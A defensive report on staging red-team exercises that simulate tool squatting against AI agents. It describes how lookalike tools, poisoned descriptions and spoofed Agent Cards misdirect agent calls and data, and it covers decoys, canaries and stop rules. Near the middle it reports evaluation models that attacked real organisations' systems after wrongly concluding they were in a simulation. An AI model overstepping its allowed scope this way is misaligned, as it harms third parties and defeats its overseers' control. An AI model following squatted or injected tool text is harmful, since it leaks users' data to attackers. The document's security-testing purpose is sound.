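# Red-team exercises that simulate tool squatting against AI agents

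## What is tool squatting, and what does a red-team exercise test?

Tool squatting is the deceptive registration or presentation of a tool so that an AI agent, or the person who configures it, uses that tool instead of the intended one. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that do things like look up an invoice or send an email. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The model chooses tools largely based on this text, so anyone who can show it plausible text may receive the call and any data it contains.

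A red-team exercise stages a tool-squatting attack with permission. A security team plants a harmless decoy tool where a squatter could put a lookalike, gives the agent ordinary work and observes where its calls and data go. Few organisations publish these exercises, so most public evidence comes from laboratory testbeds, benchmarks and researchers who registered unclaimed names. Percentages measured in a testbed may not hold in a company's own deployment.

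### How one request reaches a tool

Much of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) divides MCP into a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application. The client runs inside the host and exchanges requests with servers, which are the programs that offer tools.

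Suppose an employee asks a support agent to open a ticket about a wrong invoice. Well before that request, somebody chose which servers the application connects to, perhaps after finding them in a registry (a directory of tools, servers, skills or packages). That choice already depends on identifying each server by its name. The security vendor PolicyLayer points out that developers type server entries into configuration files by hand, where one wrong character is easy to miss. Software that selects servers automatically also relies mainly on their names and descriptions, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a survey of the protocol's risks.

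The client next asks each server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed the opening handshake, and each request now carries its own version and capability data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server responds with a name, a description and an input format for every tool, and sometimes a separate display title. The server supplies all of this information itself. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the specification, requires clients to distrust one part of it, the optional notes on how a tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server.

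The client passes the tools' names and descriptions to the model, which picks the tool that seems to fit "open a ticket". This is the second point at which the system relies on text to identify a tool. Unlike the first, it has no close counterpart in ordinary software, where a programmer would have chosen the tool in advance.

The client then sends the call, `tools/call`. The specification's sample message contains a tool name and arguments, but doesn't identify the tool's provider. If two connected servers both offer `create_ticket`, a rule determines which one gets the call. That rule, or the component that applies it, is the resolver. MCP calls for unique tool names only within a single server. For applications that combine several servers, it recommends a remedy such as putting a server identifier in front of each tool name. It warns against using the server's self-declared name for this,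 since two servers may declare the same one. A developer can ignore these recommendations and still conform to the standard. Anbiaee and colleagues identify the gap as a missing mandatory check that binds an executable component to an identity, and they make this claim testable by counting how often the wrong provider's tool runs.

Under the protocol, the tool's result goes back to the model, so a squatter who answers the call can also put text into the agent's working context. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, but that person may see little more than the tool's name and title, and would then be approving the call based on the same text that misled the model.

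### Squatting, poisoning and later changes

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, April 2025) gives the fullest definition of tool squatting and lists three vectors for it. It defines tool squatting as deceptively registering or misrepresenting a tool, capability or resource, with malicious intent, to mislead other agents or exploit the way they discover tools.

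In registration squatting, an insider with administrative rights enters a fake tool or server in the registry. In the paper's example, a rogue administrator registers a server as an advanced code analyser, gives it access to every code repository and may also rewrite the access policy so that all scanning agents can use it. The server then inserts backdoors into the code it is supposed to check. In description poisoning, an insider alters the description of a genuine tool. The paper's example is a sales-data aggregation tool whose altered description presents copying the data to an outside backup service as a normal feature. An agent that relies on this description may send the data there itself. Server spoofing, which an outsider can also attempt, means hosting a server that imitates a known tool and deceives the agents that connect to it.

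Both worked examples are invented scenarios and include no measurements. They reflect the paper's setting, a large enterprise worried mainly about its own staff, which is also why the paper proposes a registry that administrators control. The paper pays less attention than most later work to strangers who publish lookalike servers on the open internet.

Others use the term more narrowly. PolicyLayer defines tool squatting as the MCP version of typosquatting, which means registering misspelled names, such as a server called `striipe-mcp` next to the genuine `stripe-mcp`. This report uses the broader sense because an exercise confined to misspellings would miss the rogue administrator, whose entry has a correctly spelled name, and lookalikes that match a genuine tool in meaning. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a false `generate_support_incident` beside a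 genuine `create_support_ticket`. The catalogue attributes the weakness to "purely semantic" matching in the protocol itself, which slightly overstates the protocol's role, since MCP leaves the method of selection to the application and the model.

Tool poisoning here means placing instructions to the model in a tool's description or other metadata. It overlaps with squatting, but each can occur without the other. Squatting occurs alone when a decoy with a plain, truthful-sounding description and no instructions receives calls meant for the real tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives an example of poisoning alone, in which a malicious tool's description leads the model to enter the wrong recipient when it calls someone else's genuine email tool. The model never calls the malicious tool. Narajala and colleagues' sales-data example is a borderline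 case, because the tool is the right one and only its description is false. It counts as squatting to the extent that the agent ends up using a service that the tool's owner never intended.

Papers use these terms differently, so the labels can mislead anyone who compares results. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, uses "tool poisoning" for a tool that masquerades as a trusted one, which is squatting as defined here. The benchmark *MCPSecBench* (2025) tests name squatting and tool poisoning separately, but its poisoning test also involves competition for the call, because it plants a tool whose description closely fits the user's request so that the model prefers it. "Tool shadowing" means name spoofing in *MCP-38* and interference with another tool in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*. Comparing two attack success rates therefore requires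 checking what the attacker did in each test and what counted as success.

A change to a trusted tool after approval, often called a rug pull, is a separate problem. It needs no impostor, because the name, server and provider stay the same and only the tool's behaviour or description changes. MCP permits a server's tool list to change over time and provides a notification for it. Provider binding ties a tool's identity to a verified provider, so that a matching name is not enough. It would stop many squatters but not a rug pull, because the provider is still the approved one.

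One attack can use all three. A lookalike tool enters with a harmless description and passes review. Weeks later, its operator adds instructions to the description, and the agent begins to follow them in tasks unrelated to the original tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP attacks and defences, describes a related sequence called "tool squatting amplification". A squatted tool name catches the agent's first request, and injected instructions then override the agent's safety rules and steer its later choice of tools. A red team that stops recording at the first misdirected call will learn that the attacker got in, but not how far the attacker could go.

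### Agent Cards

Agents also delegate work to other agents, which creates the same weakness. The main standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. An A2A agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a short file that another agent reads before sending it a task. Google Cloud uses a slightly trimmed version of the card, and its *AgentCard* documentation lists the required contents: a name, a description, a version, the addresses where the agent can be reached, and its skills. The name and description are free text, as they are for an MCP tool.

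An agent's card is usually at a fixed path on the agent's own web domain. This makes it harder to fake than a bare name, because an impostor would have to control that domain or send the client to another one. But clients can also get cards from a registry, in which case they depend on the registry's checks. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that the client fetches the card before any trust exists, and that the card is its only source for the address it will call. A cryptographic signature can bind the card's contents to a known key. In AG2, signing and verifying are both optional, and either side can adopt its part without the other.

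Narajala and colleagues name Agent Card spoofing as a squatting vector, but they leave attacks through A2A to a later paper.

### From domain names to voice assistants

The term "tool squatting" comes from domain squatting, as Narajala and colleagues acknowledge. Domain squatting means registering web addresses that people associate with somebody else. Attackers later did the same with the names of software packages. Both attacks usually rely on the victim mistyping or misremembering a name.

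By 2018, Amazon's Alexa could open third-party applications, called skills, when a user spoke their names. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) looked for words that Alexa consistently misheard and used them to build 27 pairs of test skills, such as Coal and Call. They tested the pairs with recordings of speakers whose voices they had not used to choose the words, and repeated each request five times. The wrong skill opened at least once in 25 pairs, though in one of these it opened only 3.1% of the time. In 18 pairs, it opened in more than half of the trials. Kumar and colleagues contrasted this with typosquatting because the speech-recognition service, rather than the user, made the error.

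They kept their skills in a developer environment, away from the public. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, instead published four skills on Amazon's market to compete with a popular one that played sleep sounds. They designed the four not to collect private information. Within a month, more than 2,699 users had invoked them. Some of those users may have wanted these skills, so the total does not show how many were diverted from the original. Better evidence of diversion is that the new skills received some commands that only the original could have handled.

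A name collision, meaning two available tools with identical or confusingly similar names, can misdirect calls without any attacker. Zhang and colleagues found 66 Alexa skills that shared the spoken name "cat facts". Alexa picked one of them by a rule that Amazon did not disclose, and the choice looked random. Much the same can happen in an MCP application that has two tools with the same name. Kumar and colleagues found a complaint from a user of "Phish Geek", an Alexa skill about the rock band Phish, who had heard facts about fish. A skill called "Fish Geek" also existed, but they found no clear evidence that anyone intended the confusion.

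### The three objects of a red-team test

A red team plays the attacker against a system whose owner has agreed to the test. In a tool-squatting exercise, the team tests the agent, the software around it, and the people who approve and monitor tools.

Testers check whether the agent's model chooses the decoy over the intended tool and what data it includes in the call. They can place a canary, which is a fake credential or record, in the task. If the canary appears at the decoy, data has reached it. Testers also examine the software, which includes the client, the resolver, the registry and the access rules. They check whether the registry accepted the false entry, where the resolver sent the call and whether any rule blocked it. Reading the decoy's own log helps because the chat window can be wrong. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports cases in which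 a host displayed a message refusing the request but ran the tool anyway.

The people include whoever admits a new server, the user who confirms a call and the staff who watch the logs. What they can notice depends on what the software shows them. The same study found that every host it examined except Cline showed short summaries by default and collapsed details such as tool parameters and results. Someone who approves calls from such a summary may have little chance of spotting a false provider, so it would be unfair to record a miss as carelessness.

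Distinguishing the three matters because the same bad outcome can have several causes. If the model correctly calls `create_ticket` but the resolver sends the call to the wrong server, making the model more careful won't fix the problem.

A benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks under the same conditions on several systems so that others can compare them, as *MCPSecBench* does with three MCP hosts. Unlike a red-team exercise, it does not include the organisation's own registry, permissions and approvers, which often determine whether a squatted tool gets in.

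A scanner examines the tool or package itself, without giving the agent a task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of this approach by comparing three scanners on 67,453 agent skills from a public registry. An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Koc and colleagues attribute this largely to differences in what the scanners examine. Two look mainly for dangerous code and known malware, while the third assesses instructions and the authority a skill requests. None of them fully observes what an agent does when it runs the skill. A lookalike with clean code and a borrowed name could pass a malware check, since the harm depends on which tool the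 agent chooses.

In a tabletop exercise, staff only discuss an imagined incident. This costs little and can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to disconnect a suspicious server at night, but it doesn't show which tool the model would have called.

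## Which squatting scenarios should an exercise include?

An agent with a dozen connected servers can be attacked in far more ways than a red team has time to simulate. The team can narrow them down by asking who the attacker is, who or what makes the mistaken choice, and what the squatter gains.

An outside publisher can put a server or skill in a public registry but has no access to the company's own systems. A supplier is better placed to attack because the agent already connects to its server. Small suppliers are easy to overlook. The security company UpGuard (2026) found that the most-used GitHub server on Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers, ran code from one individual's repository, so the safety of thousands of developers depended partly on that person's account. An insider with registration rights, or an outsider who steals an administrator's password, can write false entries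 into the company's own registry.

Squatting can succeed through several different mistakes. A person may install the wrong server, or a search index may list the lookalike above the original. A model can also pick the wrong package at installation. Glow Labs documented coding agents that filled in the name of an abandoned server from their training data, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). Once both tools are connected, the model may select the decoy based on its description, or the resolver may send a correct call to the wrong provider. It helps to write down before the exercise which of these mistakes a scenario is meant to provoke.

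A squatter may want the data in a tool call, control over the answer, or a foothold on the machine. Gaining a foothold doesn't require a tool call. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched password-stealing software before the agent called any tool. A red team that starts recording at the first tool call would miss that attack, so recording should begin at installation.

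Pairing three kinds of attacker with four kinds of chooser gives twelve combinations. Some are impossible, because an outside publisher can't write to an internal registry without stolen credentials, and others lead to the same test. Five scenarios cover most of the rest.

| Scenario | Attacker | Who or what chooses wrongly | Rule that must never be broken | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
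| Lookalike name in a public registry | Outside publisher | Person installing, search index or model | No server or skill runs until someone has confirmed its publisher from a source other than its listing | A company machine starts the decoy with no such confirmation on record |
| Identical tool name on a second connected server | Supplier, or someone using a supplier's account | Resolver or model | A call meant for one provider never runs at another | The decoy's log holds a call or canary from a task that belonged to the genuine tool |
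| Unclaimed or lapsed name | Outside publisher | Person who wrote the setting, or model | The agent never contacts a name whose current owner the company has not checked | A request from the agent arrives at a test name that the red team controls |
| False entry in an internal registry | Insider, or someone using an administrator's account | Staff and software that rely on the registry | Nobody can both submit and approve an entry | The decoy entry goes live with one account behind both steps |
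| Impersonated Agent Card | Outside publisher or insider | The agent that delegates the task, or the registry it searches | No task leaves until the client has checked the card against a key or domain that the company approved earlier | A canary from the task arrives at the decoy agent |

### Lookalikes in public registries

This scenario needs a registry that accepts entries from strangers, and a person or agent who can install from it without a second check. When UpGuard compared four registries, GitHub's held 57 servers, all from established providers, while MCP.so held more than 17,000 and had no moderation. Smithery had over 3,500, and only 8% of a sample of 847 carried its badge for official vendors. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major community marketplaces for agent skills don't require a security review either. A company that permits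 only GitHub's collection has mostly ruled out this scenario, so its exercise should test whether staff can get around that restriction.

UpGuard also looked for the human error that lookalikes depend on. It compared the server names in 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, collected from public GitHub repositories. Some names were misspelled, though most of the variation was in capital letters. This is decent evidence that people enter server names carelessly, but weaker evidence of harm, because UpGuard does not report that any misspelling led to an attacker's server.

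UpGuard took 43 brand keywords from verified servers and searched for them among the unverified ones. For each official server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified servers using the same brand name, and these made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries it studied. A user looking for the server of HubSpot, a maker of sales software, could find nine, only one of which HubSpot provided. All nine were receiving traffic. A matching name doesn't prove bad intent, and UpGuard expects developers to write servers for products they use. UpGuard also sells a service that detects brand impersonation, which is a reason not to treat every shared name as an attack.

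In September 2025, researchers discovered a backdoor in `postmark-mcp`, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. It was the first confirmed malicious MCP server in a public package registry. The package used the name of the email service Postmark, and its early versions sent email as expected. A later version also sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address, which users would not have noticed because their emails still arrived.

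In a second article, UpGuard (2026) describes a slower attack, which the security firm Straiker had reported that February. The operators of a malware business called SmartLoader copied a server that connects AI applications to the Oura Ring, a wearable health tracker. They spent three months building five fake GitHub accounts that copied one another's projects and so looked like a community of contributors. They then got the altered server listed in a genuine registry. The server stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Stars, copies and download counts would have misled a buyer, which is why the rule in the table requires confirmation from outside the listing. One visible clue was that the original author did not appear among the copy's contributors.

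The largest set of cases comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with a public marketplace for skills. In the ClawHavoc campaign of January and February 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills there that installed a credential stealer on developers' machines. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives enough detail to explain why published totals range from 341 to 1,184. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed and traced 335 of them to the campaign. By mid-February the marketplace had grown beyond 10,700 skills, and Koi's count had reached 824. Antiy CERT, a Chinese security response team, counted 1,184 malicious packages in the historical repository, which would include skills no longer on offer.

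The totals differ in date and in what they count. The number of malicious skills more than doubled between Koi's two counts, but their share of the marketplace fell from about 12% to under 8%. Li and colleagues attribute "at least 1,184" skills to one coordinated campaign, whereas Bhardwaj describes the Antiy figure as covering malicious packages in the repository, without tying them all to ClawHavoc. Another scan that Bhardwaj cites, also from February 2026, covered 98,380 skills across several platforms and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. The 12% figure was the rate in one marketplace during an attack, so a red team would be wrong to treat it as the usual risk of installing a skill.

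ClawHavoc is better evidence that strangers can publish malicious skills in bulk than that name confusion brings them victims. Some malicious skills offer their own service without imitating any particular product. The same caution applies to the more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that the security company Acronis counted later in 2026. They posed as utilities, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), which doesn't specify how many were already in the earlier totals.

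Copying an existing skill is closer to squatting. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports research by Zenity Labs, published in August 2026, on attackers who cloned skills and later added credential-stealing code to the clones. One family had 1.7 million downloads. This is probably the July 2026 campaign that Li and colleagues describe, with more than 1.7 million installations. Its targets included automated machines that build and test software, which may install the same package repeatedly, so there could be far fewer victims than installations.

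### How far a publisher check can go

The rule against running a tool from an unconfirmed publisher is only practical if publishers can be found. Between July and October 2026, OX Security analysed 542,207 open-source components across npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX found an identifiable source owner for 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers. A company that enforced the rule strictly would have to reject about three MCP servers in ten, many of them presumably harmless. Staff under pressure will look for exceptions, so the exercise should include a request for one.

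Knowing who owns a server isn't enough to know what it does. In the same study, 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where nobody else could check which code was running.

Infosecurity Magazine reports the study's finding that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", but does not specify 82% of which group. The figure cannot sensibly refer to all 542,207 components, or to all MCP servers, because most of the ecosystem would then be malware. It most likely refers to the components that OX had judged malicious, though it is unclear whether that means only MCP servers or all four groups. If so, the figure describes when known attacks became malicious and does not estimate the chance that a new server is dangerous.

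Even so, if most malicious components are malicious from the start, a careful check at admission could catch them. But a component that was malicious when first observed may have been harmless when first published, and `postmark-mcp` and the cloned skills both turned malicious only after people had begun to use them. An exercise can cover both cases with one decoy that staff review when it arrives and the red team harmlessly changes a few weeks later.

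OX also found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, and code that ran on installation or loading in 16%. Among the agent skills it flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that ran on installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions telling the agent to send data out. A decoy that tests only the company's malware scanner would not test prompt injection, tool poisoning or instructions to send data out.

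OX has a commercial interest in these results. In July 2026, the month the study began, OX Security (2026) announced a platform it sells for tracking a company's agents and their MCP connections.

### An identical tool name on a second server

In this scenario, the squatter's server is already connected, and the resolver ignores the provider when two servers both offer `create_ticket`. An outsider can get this access by first succeeding with a lookalike, but a supplier already has it. The supplier can add a tool to its list at any time, and if the server runs on the supplier's own machines, the company may be unable to inspect the change.

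A red team can reproduce this by getting a decoy server approved for a routine purpose and then adding a second tool to it with the same name as a genuine one. For each call, the team needs to record both which tool the model selected and which server ran it, so that it can tell the model's errors from the resolver's.

Colliding tool names belong in an exercise wherever an agent combines servers from several suppliers, since names can collide by accident as well as through an attack. The evidence for this scenario comes mainly from laboratory tests, and none of the incidents above depended on it.

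### Unclaimed and lapsed names

This attack requires a name that something still refers to and that anyone can register. The reference may be in a settings file, an installation guide or a model's output. Language models sometimes invent package names while writing code, and an attacker can then register them, as *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) explains.

A lapsed name is harder to catch than one that nobody ever owned. Somebody checked the server when it was new, the agent has used it ever since, and no one has a reason to look again when the domain expires. OX Security's research lead describes a separate study of 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The servers shared 5,095 distinct hostnames, of which 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and a buyer would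 receive requests from any agent still set up to call them.

Six out of 5,095 is a small number, and the article doesn't say whether any agent was still calling those six. The scenario is still worth including because the attack is cheap and a company can check its own exposure in an afternoon by listing every name in its settings and looking up who holds it. The staged part of the exercise then tests whether anything would raise an alarm if a name changed hands.

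### False entries in an internal registry

Companies set up internal registries partly to keep lookalikes out. Staff and agents then have good reason to trust the registry's entries, which makes a false entry more valuable to an attacker. The attack needs an account that can publish an entry without anyone else's approval, and agents that accept entries without checking them against another source. The attacker may be an insider, like the rogue administrator Narajala and colleagues describe. An outsider could do the same after breaking in, and *package security problems for ai agents* warns of compromised registries that serve tampered files that look properly signed.

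The decoy should have a correctly spelled name and a plausible owner, since a spelling check would otherwise catch it before it reached the approval process. The registry's change log is the main evidence of whether a second person approved the entry. If someone did, the team should ask what that person looked at, because an approval given in four seconds meets the rule without a real review.

Companies rarely disclose what their own administrators have done, so published cases are weak evidence of how common this scenario is, and a lack of reports is a poor reason to leave it out.

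### Impersonated Agent Cards

This scenario applies only to companies whose agents delegate tasks to other agents. It also requires a client that accepts unsigned agent cards from a registry or a link, rather than getting cards from a domain the company has already approved. The impostor's card can copy the genuine agent's name, description and skills and change only the address.

A squatter may gain more by impersonating an agent than by impersonating a tool. A tool call contains the inputs listed for the tool, while a delegated task may contain a whole brief, with the customer's complaint, the order history and what the company is prepared to offer. The team should therefore put canaries in several parts of the task and record which ones reach the squatter.

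### Ranking the scenarios for one company

A simple way to rank scenarios is to score each one for exposure and consequence. Exposure is 0 if a precondition is missing, 1 if the attacker needs inside access or an event that hasn't happened yet, 2 if only a few known suppliers could attempt the attack, and 3 if any stranger could. Consequence is 1 for public or trivial data, 2 for customers' personal data or actions that staff can undo, and 3 for passwords, payments or code running on a company machine. Multiplying the two scores gives the order in which to work on the scenarios, but the product doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how many times more dangerous one scenario is than another.

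A fictional bicycle-parts wholesaler with twenty employees has a support agent that opens tickets, looks up invoices and tracks parcels through three MCP servers. The helpdesk and accounting companies each run one, and a volunteer runs the parcel server on his own domain. The wholesaler's one developer finds servers in open marketplaces and installs them on a laptop that also holds the accounting password. The wholesaler has no internal registry, but four people can edit the shared file that lists the agent's servers.

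| Scenario | Exposure | Consequence | Product | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike in a public registry | 3 | 3 | 9 | Nobody checks the developer's choice, and the laptop holds a password |
| Identical tool name | 2 | 2 | 4 | Any of three suppliers could add a matching tool and receive customers' details |
| False internal entry | 1 | 3 | 3 | The shared file serves as a registry, and one person can change it alone |
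| Lapsed name | 1 | 2 | 2 | The volunteer's domain is still registered, but nobody watches its expiry date |
| Impersonated Agent Card | 0 | 2 | 0 | The agent delegates nothing to other agents |

The wholesaler should stage the lookalike first, to test how the developer usually finds a server. It can look up the volunteer's domain the same day, despite the low score, because that takes minutes. If the domain lapsed, exposure would rise to 3 and the product to 6, putting that scenario ahead of the identical tool name.

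Published attacks are a good reason to raise a scenario's exposure score, but a team has little reason to lower a score just because it finds none. Scores also go out of date whenever the agent changes. If the helpdesk company began accepting tasks through A2A, the Agent Card scenario would need a new score before the wholesaler switched that feature on.

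## How is an exercise built and run without causing harm?

After choosing a scenario, the team has to simulate the attack closely enough to learn from it, without harming anyone if a step goes wrong. Most of the protection comes from work the team does before building the decoy.

The steps below use the invented example of a furniture maker with a purchasing assistant, an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays those that match an order. The assistant's one approved payment tool, `pay_invoice`, is on a server that the finance department runs. The assistant also connects to a timber supplier's server to look up prices and delivery dates. The security team wants to know whether, if a payment tool appeared on the supplier's server, the assistant would use it instead of `pay_invoice`.

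### Permission, scope and inventory

The team first gets written permission from the people who own the assistant and the payment system. It builds its own imitation of the timber supplier's server, because using the supplier's machines would require the supplier's permission too. The permission document lists the machines, accounts and registries the team may use, the exact names it may plant, the start and end dates, and a person who can halt the exercise at any hour. It also records which staff know about the test. Someone whose approvals are under test can't know the date, but at least one person in security operations must, or the company may respond to the exercise as if it were a real attack.

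The team next lists the agents and tools, with each tool's provider, permissions and credentials. It should copy the tool list that the client receives, because a settings file names the servers but not the tools they currently offer. It also needs to know what further actions each tool triggers. If `pay_invoice` emails a receipt and updates the accounts, a test payment leaves traces in two more systems. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, says that testers map these actions by reading the code or the logs of past runs.

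### A copy with no way out

The team then copies the assistant into an environment that can't reach real money, real suppliers or the open internet. In the copy, the team replaces the approved tool, `pay_invoice`, with a stand-in that has the same name, description and inputs but records payments without moving money. If the copied tool still held the live bank credentials, every trial in which the assistant behaved correctly would pay a real invoice.

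A team can wrongly believe that its test copy is sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models' hacking skills, in which a model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left it connected. Models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it searched 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

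These were not squatting exercises, but a squatting exercise could fail in the same ways. Before each session, somebody should try to reach an outside address from inside the copy by every route the agent could use, including the package installer, and confirm that each attempt fails. The team should name that person in the scope document. Many agents use a model that runs on its provider's machines, so the copy often needs access to the provider's address. The team can limit the copy's outside traffic to that address.

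Invented names also need checking. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. The furniture maker can avoid this by giving its fictional suppliers web addresses that end in `.test`, an ending reserved for testing.

The model's own caution is an unreliable safeguard. One model reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, gives more weight to the models' conduct and lists motivated reasoning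 as an alignment problem alongside the lapse in operational security.

Anthropic also thinks the model would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Stating the scope suits a hacking test better than a squatting test, where a prompt that lists the legitimate servers may reveal which one is fake. So the furniture maker keeps the assistant's everyday prompt and relies on the network block.

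### The decoy and the canaries

The decoy has a name, a description and a list of inputs. It logs each call and returns a fixed reply. It contains no code that reads files, opens connections or runs on installation. Its description covers only paying an invoice. If the team added instructions for the model to the description, the exercise would also test tool poisoning, and the team could no longer tell whether the name and an ordinary description were enough to attract the call.

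The decoy's fixed reply goes back to the model, so it can affect what the assistant does next. If the reply is an error, the assistant may try the approved tool, and the invoice will then look correctly paid at the end of the trial. If the reply is a success message, the assistant will probably tell the user that the job is done. Either choice is defensible, but the team has to use the same one throughout. The furniture maker uses the success message because a real squatter would want to avoid attention.

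The team uses fake values, called canaries, in place of real secrets. It puts a fake bank account and a fake order number in each invoice, and a fake access key in a supplier file that the assistant can read but doesn't need for a payment. Both payment tools have a free-text notes field that could carry the key. If the key reaches the decoy, the assistant has sent it more than the payment required. Every trial uses new values, so the team can trace each canary the decoy receives to one run and one document. The fake account numbers must be ones that no bank could have issued.

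Real data may still slip into a trial, so the decoy's log should keep only the canaries and the names of the fields that held data. In a related test from the Cloud Security Alliance guide, testers give an agent tasks involving personal, payment and health data and check that its logs stay readable without exposing that data.

In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a canary to test whether an agent can be made to fetch a page. The page holds a known token, and they count a success only if the token appears in the agent's reply. When they test MCP servers, they also judge only the tool's response, not the tester's input, since the tester wrote the attack. By the same rule, a canary counts in the purchasing exercise only once it appears in the decoy's log.

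### Trials and records

The comparison run uses the same requests without the decoy to measure how often the assistant fails to pay an invoice correctly anyway. Removing the decoy would shorten the tool list, which might itself affect the model's choice, so the team replaces it with an unrelated tool that returns the supplier's opening hours.

A single trial reveals little, because a model can choose differently when it gets the same request twice. The furniture maker writes ten ordinary payment requests and runs each one five times under every combination of four conditions:

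- The decoy's name is either identical to the approved tool's or merely similar (`pay_supplier_invoice`).
- Its description is either a copy of the approved tool's or a plain one in different words.
- It comes either before or after the approved tool in the list.
- The assistant runs on one of two models.

That makes 16 combinations and 800 trials. The comparison run covers both list positions and both models, which adds 200 trials. Changing one condition at a time would need fewer trials, but it could miss effects that depend on two conditions together. For instance, list order might matter only when the descriptions are the same. If a client refuses to load two tools with identical names, the identical-name trials end at setup, and the team records the refusal as a result.

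The team holds everything else fixed: the prompt, the wording of the requests, the client's version, the permissions, the model's settings and the number of tools. It clears the assistant's memory after each trial, since using a decoy once may affect whether the assistant chooses it again. It also shuffles the trials, because a provider can update a hosted model during the week. If the team ran every decoy trial on Monday and every comparison on Friday, it might mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the decoy.

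Nobody can give 1,000 payment requests proper attention, so a script approves them in the main run. The team tests human approval in a separate, shorter session with the staff who normally approve payments.

Each trial has a number, which appears on every record from discovery to the end of the task.

| Stage | What the team records | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Each server contacted and its full tool list, in order | Whether the decoy reached the client |
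| Model's input | Tool names and descriptions after any renaming by the client | Whether the model had any means of telling the providers apart |
| Selection | The tool name and arguments that the model produced | Whether the model chose the decoy |
| Approval | The text on the approval screen and the response | Whether a person could have noticed the provider |
| Routing | The server to which the client sent the call | Whether the resolver misdirected a correct choice |
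| Arrival | The log of the decoy or the stand-in, including canaries | Which data arrived, and where |
| Afterwards | Later calls, the assistant's final message and any alerts | Whether the error came to light |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) discusses PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for automated red teaming. PyRIT can send many prompts and score the replies, but it doesn't observe tool calls. If an agent replies that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can score the reply but doesn't show whether the agent tried to do it. A squatting exercise that uses PyRIT would therefore need to log tool calls separately.

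### Stopping and cleaning up

The team writes its stop conditions before the first trial. The furniture maker will stop if real bank details or personal data reach the decoy, if any connection leaves the copy by an unapproved route, if an agent outside the inventory calls the decoy, or if logging fails. It will also stop if staff begin treating the test as a real incident. Software should cut the connection automatically where it can, and a named person should decide whether to restart. Somebody also has to watch the logs as they come in. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have exposed its problem sooner.

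The team starts cleanup with a list of everything it planted. Deleting a registry entry may not be enough, because the client may have stored the old tool list, a user may have clicked "always allow", and the assistant's memory may hold a note that the timber supplier's server handles payments. Destroying the whole copy is the surest way to remove these traces. If the exercise touched a live internal registry, the team repeats the inventory and compares it with the first, entry by entry. The team keeps the logs and the decoy's definition so that it can run the same test after a fix.

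Names registered outside the company need maintenance for longer. If the team registered a domain for the exercise, someone has to keep renewing it until no setting refers to it, so that it doesn't lapse.

### Adapting the Cloud Security Alliance guide

The Cloud Security Alliance guide sorts threats to agents into twelve categories and gives test steps for each. The three parts of the guide closest to tool squatting contain no step-by-step test for it, so a team has to adapt them.

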